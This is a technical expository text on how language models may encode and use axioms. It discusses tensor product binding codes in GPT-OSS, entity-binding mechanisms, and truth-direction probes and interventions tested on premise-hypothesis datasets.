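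The law holds again if each coordinate of a cone must be positive or zero, negative or zero, exactly zero, or free. This rules out the diagonal ray B. Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter proved in 2020 that these axis-aligned cones can represent any consistent set of axioms that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For axioms with relations, such as "everyone with a child is a parent", the guarantee holds only up to a fixed depth of nesting. Each coordinate has four options, so Wolter describes finding such cones as closer to search than to machine learning. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, which is a reason to doubt that it would arrive at exactly this encoding by itself.

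### What adding a vector can do

Regions describe where the states for birds and fliers must lie. An axiom that arrives in a prompt has to change those states, and the simplest change is to add a vector v for the axiom to all of them, as steering does. Suppose that a later readout scores each state along a direction w. Then

w·(x + v) = w·x + w·v.

The second term, w·v, is the same for every x. If w = (0, 1) measures "can fly" and v = (0, 2), then Tweety at (1, 0) and a trout at (−1, 0) both go from 0 to 2. Further linear layers do not make the shift depend on x, because multiplying by a matrix A gives w·Ax + w·Av, and w·Av is also the same for every x. Real transformers rescale the residual stream before the final readout, so the shift is not perfectly constant, but the rescaling does not single out birds. The result is the bias network, which outputs "fly" more often for everything.

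An added axiom can therefore work as a premise only if a later non-linear step combines it with something else. Let b, v and f be directions at right angles for "bird", the axiom and "can fly", and let a layer perform

x′ = x + f · max(0, b·x + v·x − 1).

| State | b·x | v·x | Amount of f added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, axiom present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird, axiom absent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout, axiom present | 0 | 1 | 0 |
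| Trout, axiom absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the vector v affects only birds, and removing it removes the conclusion, so it passes those two tests for a premise. But v only switches on a connection between birds and flying that is already in the weights, as in the rule network. The network can't use the statement that every bird can swim unless training installed another unit for it. Reversing the axiom would also need another unit, because v has no parts that correspond to "bird" and "fly".

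For a new axiom to work, the condition and the consequence have to come from the stream, as in the premise network. A layer could unbind them from a tensor product code and then add q in proportion to p·x, where p, q and x are all activations. That requires multiplying activations by one another, which neither a fixed matrix nor a single threshold unit does exactly. Attention does multiply activations, so a transformer could apply an axiom this way, though this does not establish that it does. If adding a vector produces the expected answer about Tweety, the vector could still be acting as a constant shift or a switch. Ruling out a constant shift requires testing at least one case the axiom does not cover, such as a trout, and ruling out a switch requires an axiom that the model could not have learned in training.

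### When a network encodes a knowledge base

*A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) formally defines what it takes, in general, for a network to encode an axiom. The definition starts from a knowledge base L, a set of sentences. An interpretation assigns "true" or "false" to each basic statement, and the models of L, written M_L, are the interpretations that make every sentence in L true.

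On the network's side, the definition considers the states that the network settles into, returns to for ever or gets ever closer to. A function i maps each of these states to a set of interpretations, and an aggregation step, usually union or intersection, combines the sets into one, written M_N. The network is a neural model of L if

∅ ⊂ M_N ⊆ M_L,

that is, if M_N is not empty and contains only models of L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, L implies another set of sentences L′ exactly when M_N ⊆ M_L′. A neural model never violates the axioms. A semantic encoding also has the right consequences, and no others.

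Odense and d'Avila Garcez use a network of four units, A, B, h and C, as an example. Suppose A means "Tweety is a sparrow", B means "Tweety is a parrot" and C means "Tweety is a bird". The knowledge base consists of the sentences "C if A", "C if B" and "A". A unit's next value is 1 if its total input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A receives a constant input of 1 and B a constant input of −1, so after the first step A is always on and B is always off. The hidden unit h receives A + B − 1, and C receives h − 1.

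If the network starts in the state (0, 1, 0, 1), with the units in the order A, B, h, C, it moves to (1, 0, 1, 0) and then to (1, 0, 1, 1), where it stays. In this final state, Tweety is a sparrow and a bird, but not a parrot.

In ordinary logic, the knowledge base has two models. A and C are true in both, and B is true in only one. M_N contains only the model in which B is false, so the network is a neural model. It is not a semantic encoding, because "not B" is true in that model but does not follow from the three sentences. It would be one under the logic programming convention that Odense and d'Avila Garcez have in mind, which treats whatever cannot be derived as false. To get a semantic encoding in ordinary logic, we can connect B to itself with weight 1. Its input is then B − 1, so it keeps its starting value. The network now has two final states, one for each model, and their union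 is exactly M_L.

If the function i may be arbitrary, a network with a single stable state encodes any knowledge base, because we can declare that the state stands for all of the knowledge base's models. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this with Hilary Putnam's argument that, under a suitable mapping, every physical system implements every automaton. They therefore require i to come from a restricted class, for instance one in which each basic statement has its own unit. Researchers who train probes face the same problem, since a flexible enough probe could do the computation that they credit to the network. Requiring each statement to be readable along one direction would also restrict i.

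Even with a sensible i, the definition does not require a vector that represents the axiom. In the sparrow network, the units stand for "sparrow", "parrot" and "bird", and the sentence "C if A" exists only as connections from A through h to C. By this definition, the rule network encodes "every bird can fly", but a network that stored the sentence exactly in a tensor product code and still treated Tweety as a bird that cannot fly would not encode it.

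## How language models bind words to their places in a statement

Engineers do not build tensor product codes into language models, so if a model has one, training produced it. McCoy and colleagues looked for one with a method they call DISCOVER. They fit the tensor product formula to a network's activations, replace the activations with the formula's output, and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

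### Replacing activations with a formula

The method is easiest to follow in a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into one vector, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order.

The letters are the fillers. The analyst has to guess the roles, such as each letter's position counted from the left. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the fixed vector b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list. The original decoder then receives the formula's output instead of the encoder's. If it still produces the right list, the formula has captured everything the decoder needs. This is harder than training a successful probe, which can pick one feature out of a vector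 and ignore the rest.

How well the formula fits depends on the guess about roles. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the reversing network from different random starting weights. When each letter's role combined its position from the left with its position from the right, the decoder got at least 99.98% of the lists right in every copy. The fit was poor when roles used only the position from the left, or when every letter had the same role, which ignores order. But DISCOVER does not find order in every network. The formula that ignores order fitted well when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the order of the input is irrelevant.

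One reason is that the formula is rigid. With positions from the left as roles, the codes must satisfy

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z),

because the two S terms cancel and V replaces Q in first place. Nothing forces the vectors of a trained network to obey such equations.

A language model has no single vector for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore started with the vector of the full stop, the earliest token that can contain information about the whole sentence. In seven models, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes, whether it received the models' own vectors or the formula's versions of them. The full stop's vector therefore contains enough information to determine who helped whom. But because the decoder was trained separately, the experiment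 does not show whether the models themselves use this information.

### Six tasks for GPT-OSS

To find out whether a model uses such a code, the researchers studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, whose weights are public, on six tasks. The model evaluated expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, predicted the output of short Python programs, solved syllogisms, and rewrote English sentences in three ways: in the passive, in the present tense, and as questions.

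In one of the syllogisms, the premises are "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters". The model is given four statements and has to pick the first one that follows from the premises, which here is "No gamblers are polite agents". The prompt's format makes it answer without writing out any reasoning. It got 76% of the syllogisms right, its lowest score on the six tasks. It scored 94% on passives and over 96% on each of the other four.

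McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula for each of the model's 25 layers. They then replaced the vectors of the input at every layer, except in the opening part of the prompt that never changed, and let the model generate its answer from the replacements. They compared five guesses about what each token's vector contains. For the word "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", the guesses are:

| Role scheme | Contents of the vector for "helped" |
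|---|---|
| Bag of words | "the", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
| Position, own word only | "helped", with two words before it |
| Position, all words so far | "the", "spy" and "helped", each with its distance from both ends of the text so far |
| Task-specific, own word only | "helped" as the verb |
| Task-specific, all words so far | "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject and "helped" as the verb, each role also marked with the place of "helped" |

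The last scheme gave the best approximation on all six tasks. The largest gap between the model's own accuracy and its average accuracy with replaced vectors was 2.36%, in arithmetic. On five tasks, the scheme had more roles than its closest rival, and so more numbers to adjust, which could explain its better fit. On syllogisms, however, it fitted better with fewer roles, 1,772 against 1,956.

Each problem in the syllogism task has two premises and four candidate conclusions. A word's role is the sentence it appears in and its position in that sentence. The code for "All gamblers are painters" contains "all" as the second premise's quantifier (a word such as "all", "some" or "no"), "gamblers" as its subject and "painters" as its predicate. "Every bird can fly" has the same form, so the result bears directly on the binding claim for axioms.

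This evidence bears less directly on whether axioms can serve as premises, because the candidate conclusions get the same kind of code as the premises. The candidate "All gamblers are polite agents" is false if the premises are true, yet the model stores it by the same formula as "All gamblers are painters", with a different label for the sentence. Something outside the code has to make the model reason from the premises and evaluate the candidates.

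The formula does suggest where that happens. It adds one contribution for each word in its place, and no term in the sum compares the "painters" of one premise with the "painters" of the other, though a valid syllogism depends on that match. Once the researchers have replaced the input vectors, the model only has to produce the answer. If it compares the premises at all in these runs, it must do so while producing the answer, working, much like the premise network, from statements whose parts are bound but which contain no conclusion.

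The model might also be using a shortcut. It could get the gamblers example right without comparing any nouns, by picking the conclusion that starts with "No" whenever a premise does. Replacing the input faithfully would preserve this shortcut just as well as it would preserve reasoning.

### Changing a word or its place

If the activations are sums of terms that each represent a word in its place, then subtracting one term and adding another should change a single part of a statement. McCoy and colleagues tested this with 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, making 100 edits of each kind. On average, the model responded as if its input had been changed in the same way 90.3% of the time.

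Some edits replaced one filler with another. For example, in −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the term for 3 in its place and added the term for 8 there, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the Python task, the researchers changed which function the program called and got the matching output in 95% of cases.

Other edits kept the word but changed its role. These are more interesting for axioms, because a change of roles turns "every bird can fly" into its reversal. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then rewrote the sentence in the present tense, describing the economists as polite instead of the tourists. These edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases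 and 95.8% for relative clauses.

Edits like these could succeed by changing a word's position in the sentence, regardless of grammar. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences in which the same shift has different grammatical effects. "Popular" moves from fifth to eighth place when "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian". It also does so when "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian". If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other.

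The swapped edits almost never worked with prepositional phrases like these, but the results were less clear with relative clauses. In the worst of the eight comparisons, the swapped edits worked 39% and 61% of the time, while the correct ones worked 98% and 100%. GPT-OSS therefore seems to track grammatical places, but not independently of word order.

The 31 kinds of edit include syllogisms, but McCoy and colleagues discuss only examples from arithmetic, code and English sentences, and leave the details of the syllogism edits to a supplement. The average of 90.3% doesn't show how well the syllogism edits worked. Editing a premise should change what follows from it, whereas moving "polite" changes a sentence that the model has to rewrite.

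A good test would swap the roles of "gamblers" and "painters" in the second premise, so that it becomes "All painters are gamblers". "No gamblers are polite agents" would no longer follow, because some gamblers may be polite agents who aren't painters. The correct conclusion would be "Some gamblers are not polite agents", since the task assumes that painters exist, and all of them are gamblers and none are polite agents. A model that reasoned from the edited premise would give this new answer, while one that used the shortcut of matching "No" with "No" would still give the old one.

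### Why one token is not enough

Under the best-fitting scheme, every token after "polite" has its own record of "polite" and its place, so the edits above changed all those records at every layer. When the researchers repeated the edits on only the vectors of the edited word, swapping one filler for another still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much worse.

A likely explanation is that the later tokens still contained the old arrangement. If only the vector for "polite" is changed to link the word to the economists, the vectors for "tourists" and the full stop still link it to the tourists, and the model uses those vectors too. McCoy and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity fairly close to the word itself but spreads information about structure over several tokens.

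This weakens the idea that each axiom has one direction. To turn "every bird can fly" into its reversal, one would have to change the roles of "bird" and "can fly" in the vectors of several tokens. The change would differ from token to token, because each role includes the place of the token that holds the record, and from layer to layer, because each layer has its own formula. The axiom therefore differs from its reversal by a set of vectors, and adding a single vector at a single token would resemble the confined edits that worked poorly.

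Within one token and one layer, the formula assigns the whole axiom a fixed vector, the sum of the vectors for its parts in their places. Suppose the axiom has three parts, "every", "bird" and "can fly", and that the vectors for different parts in different places have length one and are at right angles to each other. The dot product with this sum is 3 for "every bird can fly", 2 for "every bird can sing", and 1 for "everything that can fly is a bird", because only the quantifier is in the same place. A probe with a threshold between 2 and 3 would detect the axiom.

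But the model may never use that direction as a unit. It could unbind "bird" and "can fly" separately whenever it needs them. A successful probe would then support the encoding claim without showing whether the model handles the axiom whole or in parts.

### Combinations that the formula has not met

A close fit does not prove that word and place are separable. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can act as a lookup table with an unrelated entry for each combination of the two. To demonstrate this, McCoy and colleagues built two networks whose codes they knew. DISCOVER fitted both well, even though one used tensor products and the other gave every combination its own random vector.

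To tell such codes apart, the researchers kept some combinations out of the data used to fit the formula. For example, they might fit it to lists with the letter C in every position except the third, then test it on a list with C in third place. The formula can predict the new code if the network builds "C in third place" from a code for C and a code for third place, but not if the network uses an unrelated vector. As expected, DISCOVER handled the new combinations in the network with tensor products and failed in the other one.

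A model without systematic binding can still get some new combinations right by luck. Suppose that in the list A M C D Q W, the letters A, C and D are in positions that are new for them. The model could place M, Q and W, then put the three remaining letters into the three gaps at random. One of the six possible arrangements is right. With n new combinations, the chance of success is 1/n!, where n! is the number of ways to arrange n things. McCoy and colleagues used this generous figure as their baseline.

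The formulas for all seven models' full stops beat the baseline comfortably in nearly every layer tested. In GPT-OSS, the formulas for five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic, also did so when there were several new combinations. On the examples that the researchers used to tune the method, each with two new combinations, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms and 43% for arithmetic, where the baseline is 50%. GPT-OSS may therefore store "3 as the second number" in a way that one cannot predict from how it stores 3 elsewhere, even though the formula fits arithmetic well when none of the combinations are new.

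For syllogisms, the researchers withheld nouns, but not quantifiers, from particular places. The result is good evidence that the model has separable codes for "gamblers" and for the subject of a premise, but it doesn't show whether "all" has the same code in different premises.

These tests depend heavily on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In the three models on which the researchers tuned the penalty for sentences, accuracy on new combinations was zero without it and between 86% and 90% with it. This dependence is some reason for suspicion, but without the penalty the formula can learn a lookup table even when the network has a systematic code. The network with random vectors for each combination had no such code for DISCOVER to find.

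The withheld combinations were new to the formula but not to the language models. Earlier work found that neural networks often handle familiar words poorly in unfamiliar positions. In one study cited by McCoy and colleagues, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic codes only for combinations in its training data. If so, a model that encodes "every bird can fly" correctly might still fail to encode a more unusual axiom.

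### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues take their results to support Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. Part of their argument is that the edits in GPT-OSS worked only 90.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, because edits would sometimes fail even in a perfectly symbolic model if its roles differed slightly from the ones the analyst guessed.

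The researchers' other argument comes from the decoder that reconstructed sentences from the full stop. For complicated sentences, it did better on the formula's output than on the real activations, even though it had trained on the real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 71% on the real activations and 96% on the formula's output. The researchers infer that the activations contain a noisy version of the structure, which the decoder learned to use and the formula reproduces without the noise. The noise might be imprecision in the encoding itself, or it might be other information that the full stop carries for later words, which would count as noise only for someone trying to recover the sentence.

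The evidence is narrow. The inputs came from templates, and a short program could solve every task perfectly. The analysts chose the roles from their knowledge of each task, which would be difficult for ordinary prose. They studied the internal use of the code in only one model, and this took over 3,000 hours of GPU time. A good fit also shows only that the formula contains whatever the model needs. The formula may contain more, so the success of "all words so far" does not prove that every token stores every earlier word.

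### Tags and pointers for individual facts

Research on entity binding asks how a model keeps track of which properties belong to which things, and it gives a different picture of the same ability. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied contexts such as one that describes a green square and a blue circle. They concluded from changes to the activations that models attach a vector, which they call a binding ID, to each thing and to its property. In simplified form, the stream holds

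green + t₁, square + t₁, blue + t₂, circle + t₂,

at four different tokens. To find the colour of the square, the model looks for the colour with the matching tag. Feng and Steinhardt observed this in every sufficiently large model of two families, Pythia and LLaMA. The tags form a continuous subspace, and the closer two tags are in it, the harder it is for a model to keep them apart.

In this simple form, a tag marks which words belong together but not what each one does. That is enough for "green square", where nobody would mistake the shape for the colour, but not for "cats chase dogs", where giving both animals the same tag leaves open which is chasing. The same problem arises with an axiom. A tag shared by "bird" and "can fly" would separate them from "fish" and "can swim", but the model would need something more, such as a role, to identify which of the two is the condition.

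Feng, Russell and Steinhardt later used binding information to build propositional probes, which decode whole facts from activations. The probes detect names and properties at individual tokens, then pair up the ones that the model has bound. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they recover both facts without mixing up the jobs. In some cases, such as prompts with hidden instructions to mislead the model, the decoded facts remained correct while the model's answers were wrong. A model can evidently hold a bound fact and answer as if it did not, so finding the fact in its activations does not show that the model uses it as a premise.

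How a model retrieves a bound fact depends on how many facts it is given. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks, using facts such as "Ann loves pie" and questions such as "Who loves pie?" Earlier work on short lists had found that models use position. If "pie" is in the third fact, the model retrieves the person in the third fact. In longer lists, position becomes unreliable for facts in the middle. The models then also find Ann through the word bound to her, "pie", or through a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". A simple causal model that combines all three methods matched the language models' predictions 95% of the time.

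The same weakness might appear when a prompt contains many axioms. If a model looks up the consequence of "bird" by position, it may return the consequence of a neighbouring axiom, even though the residual stream represents each axiom correctly. Testing a model on one axiom at a time would miss this error.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a two-step process by which models retrieve what a character in a story believes. Suppose Ann fills a bottle with beer, Bob fills a cup with tea, and neither sees what the other does. According to the paper, the model gives every character, object and content an identifier based on its order in the story. The vector for "beer" also collects the identifiers for Ann and the bottle. When asked what Ann thinks is in the bottle, the model finds the vector with those two identifiers and retrieves the identifier of the content.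 It then uses that identifier to fetch the word "beer". The paper mainly studies Llama-3-70B-Instruct, along with a smaller Qwen model and a larger Llama model.

Between the two steps, the model's working state contains an address rather than the answer. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al.) describes something similar in abstract reasoning, where parts of the attention step first work with abstract variables and others later fetch their values. If models handle axioms this way, a researcher who searched the final token for "every bird can fly" might find only a pointer to where the prompt states it, even though the model could still be using the axiom.

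*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives another reason not to expect a model to store everything in one place. The researchers gave models descriptions of objects in seven boxes, then operations that changed the contents. They trained 100 classifiers, one per object, to read the current state from the activations. In the final token's residual stream in Llama-3.1-70B, they found no consistent record of what all the boxes contained.

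This is consistent with the scheme that fitted GPT-OSS best, in which each token contains all the words so far. A vector can contain "The peach is in box 1. Move the peach to box 2" word for word without marking the peach as being in box 2. The model could work out the peach's location later, when a question makes it relevant.

Attention never carries information backwards, so retracting an axiom with a later "forget that" leaves the vectors of "every bird can fly" unchanged. The retraction can only affect the vectors of later tokens and what those tokens retrieve. A pattern that persists at the original sentence is therefore not evidence that the model still uses the axiom as a premise, and researchers should look for the change at later tokens.

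### From Ann to every bird

The facts in these examples of entity binding concern individuals, such as Ann, a square or a bottle. The syllogisms that McCoy and colleagues used are general statements, whose parts are also bound, but retrieving them makes different demands on the model. The question "Who loves pie?" repeats a word from the fact that answers it, whereas "Can Tweety fly?" shares no word with the condition of "every bird can fly", so the model has to connect Tweety to "bird" before it can connect "bird" to "can fly".

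Two lookups in a row could do this, each of the kind that models use for individuals. Such a chain would work even for an axiom that was absent from the model's training data, unlike the rule network. But it would not be enough to use the axiom correctly, because "some birds can fly" binds the same condition to the same consequence. A model that only followed the link from "bird" to "can fly" would conclude from either sentence that Tweety can fly. To reason correctly, it has to use the quantifier to determine whether the link applies to Tweety. The formula for GPT-OSS stores the quantifier in its own place, where later computation could find it, but a model could store "all" without applying the link to every bird.

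## Whether a conclusion follows when its premise is moved along a truth direction

Even if a model stores every part of "every bird can fly" in its place, it must also treat the sentence as true, at least for the sake of argument, before it can reason from it. A truth direction separates statements that are true, or that the model treats as true, from false ones. If this direction also records which premises the model treats as true, moving a premise along it should change what the model concludes.

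### Finding a truth direction

Every method starts from the activations for a set of statements, usually at the last token of each statement and in a single layer. The simplest method subtracts the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

θ = (mean of x over true statements) − (mean of x over false statements).

Logistic regression instead turns a state's position along θ into a probability,

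p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

so that a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training then adjusts θ to minimise the sum of −ln p(x) over the true statements and −ln(1 − p(x)) over the false ones.

The difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose two true statements have the states (3, 4) and (3, −2), and two false ones have (1, 3) and (1, −3). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 1). Along that direction, the false statement at (1, 3) scores 5, higher than the true one at (3, −2), which scores 4. Logistic regression would settle near (1, 0), which separates all four statements, because only the first number depends reliably on truth. But turning the average false state into the average true one requires adding (2, 1).

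Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2023, needs no labels. It uses pairs of states, x⁺ for a statement and x⁻ for its negation, and looks for the probe that minimises the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises probes that give both statements 50%. If a probe gives 90% and 20%, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and if it gives 50% twice, the loss is 0.25. A probe that gave 0 to every truth and 1 to every falsehood would also have zero loss, so one needs outside knowledge to tell which end of the direction is "true".

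Burns and colleagues' probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, even when the prompt was misleading. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that truth directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures. They also moved a false statement's activations along the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, which made the model more likely to call that statement true. To show that the statement served as a premise, the move would also have to change the model's verdict on a conclusion that follows from it.

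### Moving a premise

To test whether a conclusion follows when its premise is moved along a truth direction, Schouten and colleagues built prompts from two datasets. EntailmentBank contains grade-school science questions. In one prompt, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during the winter there, and the hypothesis labels one of the answers correct or incorrect. Other premises in the dataset are general statements much like axioms, such as "Plasma is a kind of state of matter". The second dataset, SNLI, contains descriptions of pictures. A premise may be that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The prompts also label each premise "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers could affirm or deny it by changing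 one word.

They used the models Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, OLMo-7b, and a version of OLMo-7b trained further to follow instructions. Their probes took as input the activations at the full stop after the hypothesis. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. Besides the three methods above, they used a variant of contrast-consistent search because the original gave unstable results on their data. The variant makes x⁺ and x⁻ as close to mirror images of each other as possible.

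In Llama2-13b, a difference-of-means probe trained on science hypotheses alone gave the hypotheses an average probability of 50% when no premises came first. After affirmed premises, the average was 72% for hypotheses that the premises entailed and 30% for those they contradicted.

The researchers ran the intervention on Llama2-13b, using the science questions. In layers 8 to 14, they changed the activations of the word "correct" and the full stop after it to move affirmed premises towards the "false" end of a truth direction. They then measured where the hypothesis lay along the same direction. The probability of entailed hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose.

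The opposite effects rule out the possibility that the model simply repeats its last verdict, which it could do because every sentence in these prompts ends in "correct" or "incorrect". If it did so, moving the premise towards "false" would have lowered the probability of both kinds of hypothesis.

It is harder to rule out that the shift merely garbled the premise. Garbling would move the hypotheses back towards the probabilities they have without premises, which would also lower the entailed ones and raise the contradicted ones, as observed. Schouten and colleagues do have some evidence against this. They made all the shifts the same length, yet shifts along the direction from logistic regression had less effect than the others, so the direction mattered as well as the size. (The smaller effect fits the two-number example, since the direction that separates states best need not be the one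 that changes them most.) But they describe no comparison with a random direction. They also moved denied premises towards "true", which is a better test because entailed hypotheses should become more probable if the model accepts the premise, but not if the premise is garbled. They report the result of that test only in a graph in an appendix.

The shift's ten-point effect is also much smaller than the effect of rewriting the premise. When the researchers changed "correct" to "incorrect" in the text, a typical probe in Llama2-13b fell 26 points for entailed hypotheses, from 85% to 59%. The shift therefore reproduced less than half of that effect. The rest may come from parts of the computation that the shift didn't change, such as attention to the earlier words of the premise.

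The outcome measure is another weakness. Schouten and colleagues showed that a premise's position along the direction affects the hypothesis's position, but did not check whether the model would then answer differently. A change in position may not change the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which a model could encode the correct answer and still generate a wrong one.

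### Scrambled premises

If a truth direction tracked inference and nothing else, irrelevant text would leave a hypothesis where it was. To measure how far the probes depart from this, Schouten and colleagues first defined the premise effect,

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h),

where p(h) is the probability of the hypothesis on its own and p(h; q⁺) its probability after an affirmed premise. They then expressed four kinds of error as multiples of it:

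- E1 = |p(h; scrambled premise) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E3 = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, or zero if this is negative
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

Here q⁻ is the denied premise. E3 is zero if a model accepts whatever the text asserts, because denying a premise should then never move the hypothesis's probability in the same direction as affirming it. E4 is zero if the model instead uses its own estimate of whether the premise is true, regardless of what the text asserts. For example, suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 50% on its own and 80% after the affirmed premise. If the probability is 40% after the denied premise, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1.33. If it is 60%, E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67. Either way of treating premises can be coherent, but a model can't follow both at once.

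The awkward results are for E1 and E2. The researchers scrambled premises by replacing their letters at random, so "Fog is made of water droplets" became "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk". The table gives the errors on the science questions in the layer where each probe was most accurate.

| Model and training of the probe | Difference of means: scrambled | Difference of means: unrelated | Logistic regression: scrambled | Logistic regression: unrelated |
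|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, without premises | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Llama2-7b, with premises | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama2-13b, without premises | 1.48 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Llama2-13b, with premises | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A value of 1 means gibberish moved the probe as far as the real premise did. Many of the probes trained without premises came close to 1, and in the larger model they exceeded it.

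The same probes can still be accurate, because E1 and E2 measure the size of a change but not its direction. With real premises in the prompt, the difference-of-means probe in the third row was right 94% of the time. Gibberish could push some hypotheses up and others down, whether or not they are correct, while real premises mostly push them the right way. Training on hypotheses alone also does nothing to make a probe less sensitive to the effect of extra text on the activations, which may be why training with premises reduced the errors.

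On the science questions, the unrelated premises were distractors that had once ranked as potentially relevant, so they are a weaker test than their name suggests. For a question about poor visibility in fog, one of them was that clouds and dust block visible light. That does not explain the effect of the scrambled premises. Because of that effect, a single hypothesis moving along a truth direction after a new sentence is poor evidence that the model inferred anything from the sentence. Testing for inference requires comparing many hypotheses, including some that the sentence contradicts.

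On the science questions, the Llama probes trained with premises mostly followed what the text said, with E3 never above 0.13 and E4 at least 1. The results on the picture descriptions were less clear. One accurate probe in Llama2-7b gave hypotheses an average probability of 51% without a premise, but it gave entailed hypotheses 93% after an affirmed premise and 77% after a denied one. Its E3 was 0.63, so a denied premise often moved the probability in the same direction as an affirmed one. For example, the probability that the children are wet could rise even after the text called a description of children playing in water incorrect. The model had not seen the picture, so it had no independent reason to reject the text. It may have used the rejected description as evidence of roughly what the picture showed, or the probe may have responded to "wet" because the premise mentioned "water".

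### Acceptance and content

The intervention supports the idea that a premise's status passes to its conclusion. We can summarise it, ignoring the effects of gibberish, as

change in the hypothesis = a(q) × r(q, h),

where a(q) is how far the premise lies along the truth direction, and r(q, h) is positive if the premise supports the hypothesis, negative if it contradicts it, and zero if it does neither. Moving the premise changes a. The opposite effects on entailed and contradicted hypotheses come from r.

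The truth direction indicates only whether a premise is accepted, not what it says. Premises about winter in New York and premises about plasma were moved along the same θ, so θ can't distinguish one premise from another. It is like a tick in Achilles' notebook beside each sentence the Tortoise has accepted. If a prompt contains both "every bird can fly" and "every fish can swim", both may be ticked, and a layer that received only the ticks could not compute what Tweety can do. The content has to come from the rest of the activations, for instance from a code that binds "bird" and "can fly" to their places.

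The experiment also doesn't show that the model gets r from the content of the premise. The science premises are general knowledge, so accepting one may only activate a connection already in the weights, like the vector v in the earlier example. One could test this by putting several invented axioms, such as "every wug can swim", in one prompt and moving only one of them. If the model reasons from their content, the conclusions that depend on that axiom should weaken and the other conclusions should not change. Schouten and colleagues suggest training probes to detect the relation between two sentences, and other researchers have looked for directions that mark whole arguments as valid.

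### Negation and other features

Truth directions may also not be about truth. The negated sentences that defeated Azaria and Mitchell's probes are one reason to think so. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation, which is that truth occupies two dimensions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the state that depends on truth is then

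τg + τsk,

where g is a general truth direction and k is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. For affirmative sentences this is τ(g + k), so the difference of means is 2(g + k). For negated sentences it is τ(g − k), and the probe's score is

2τ(g + k)·(g − k) = 2τ(|g|² − |k|²).

If g has length 1 and k has length 2, every true negated sentence scores −6 and every false one scores 6, so the probe misclassifies all of them. If the lengths are equal, the probe cannot separate true negated sentences from false ones, and if g is longer, it classifies them correctly.

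Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between k and g changes from layer to layer. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, k accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers g accounted for more than k. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences behaved much as the formula predicts. They ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in the middle layers. So the objection from negation holds against probes in early layers, but it doesn't show that models lack a truth direction that also works for negated sentences.

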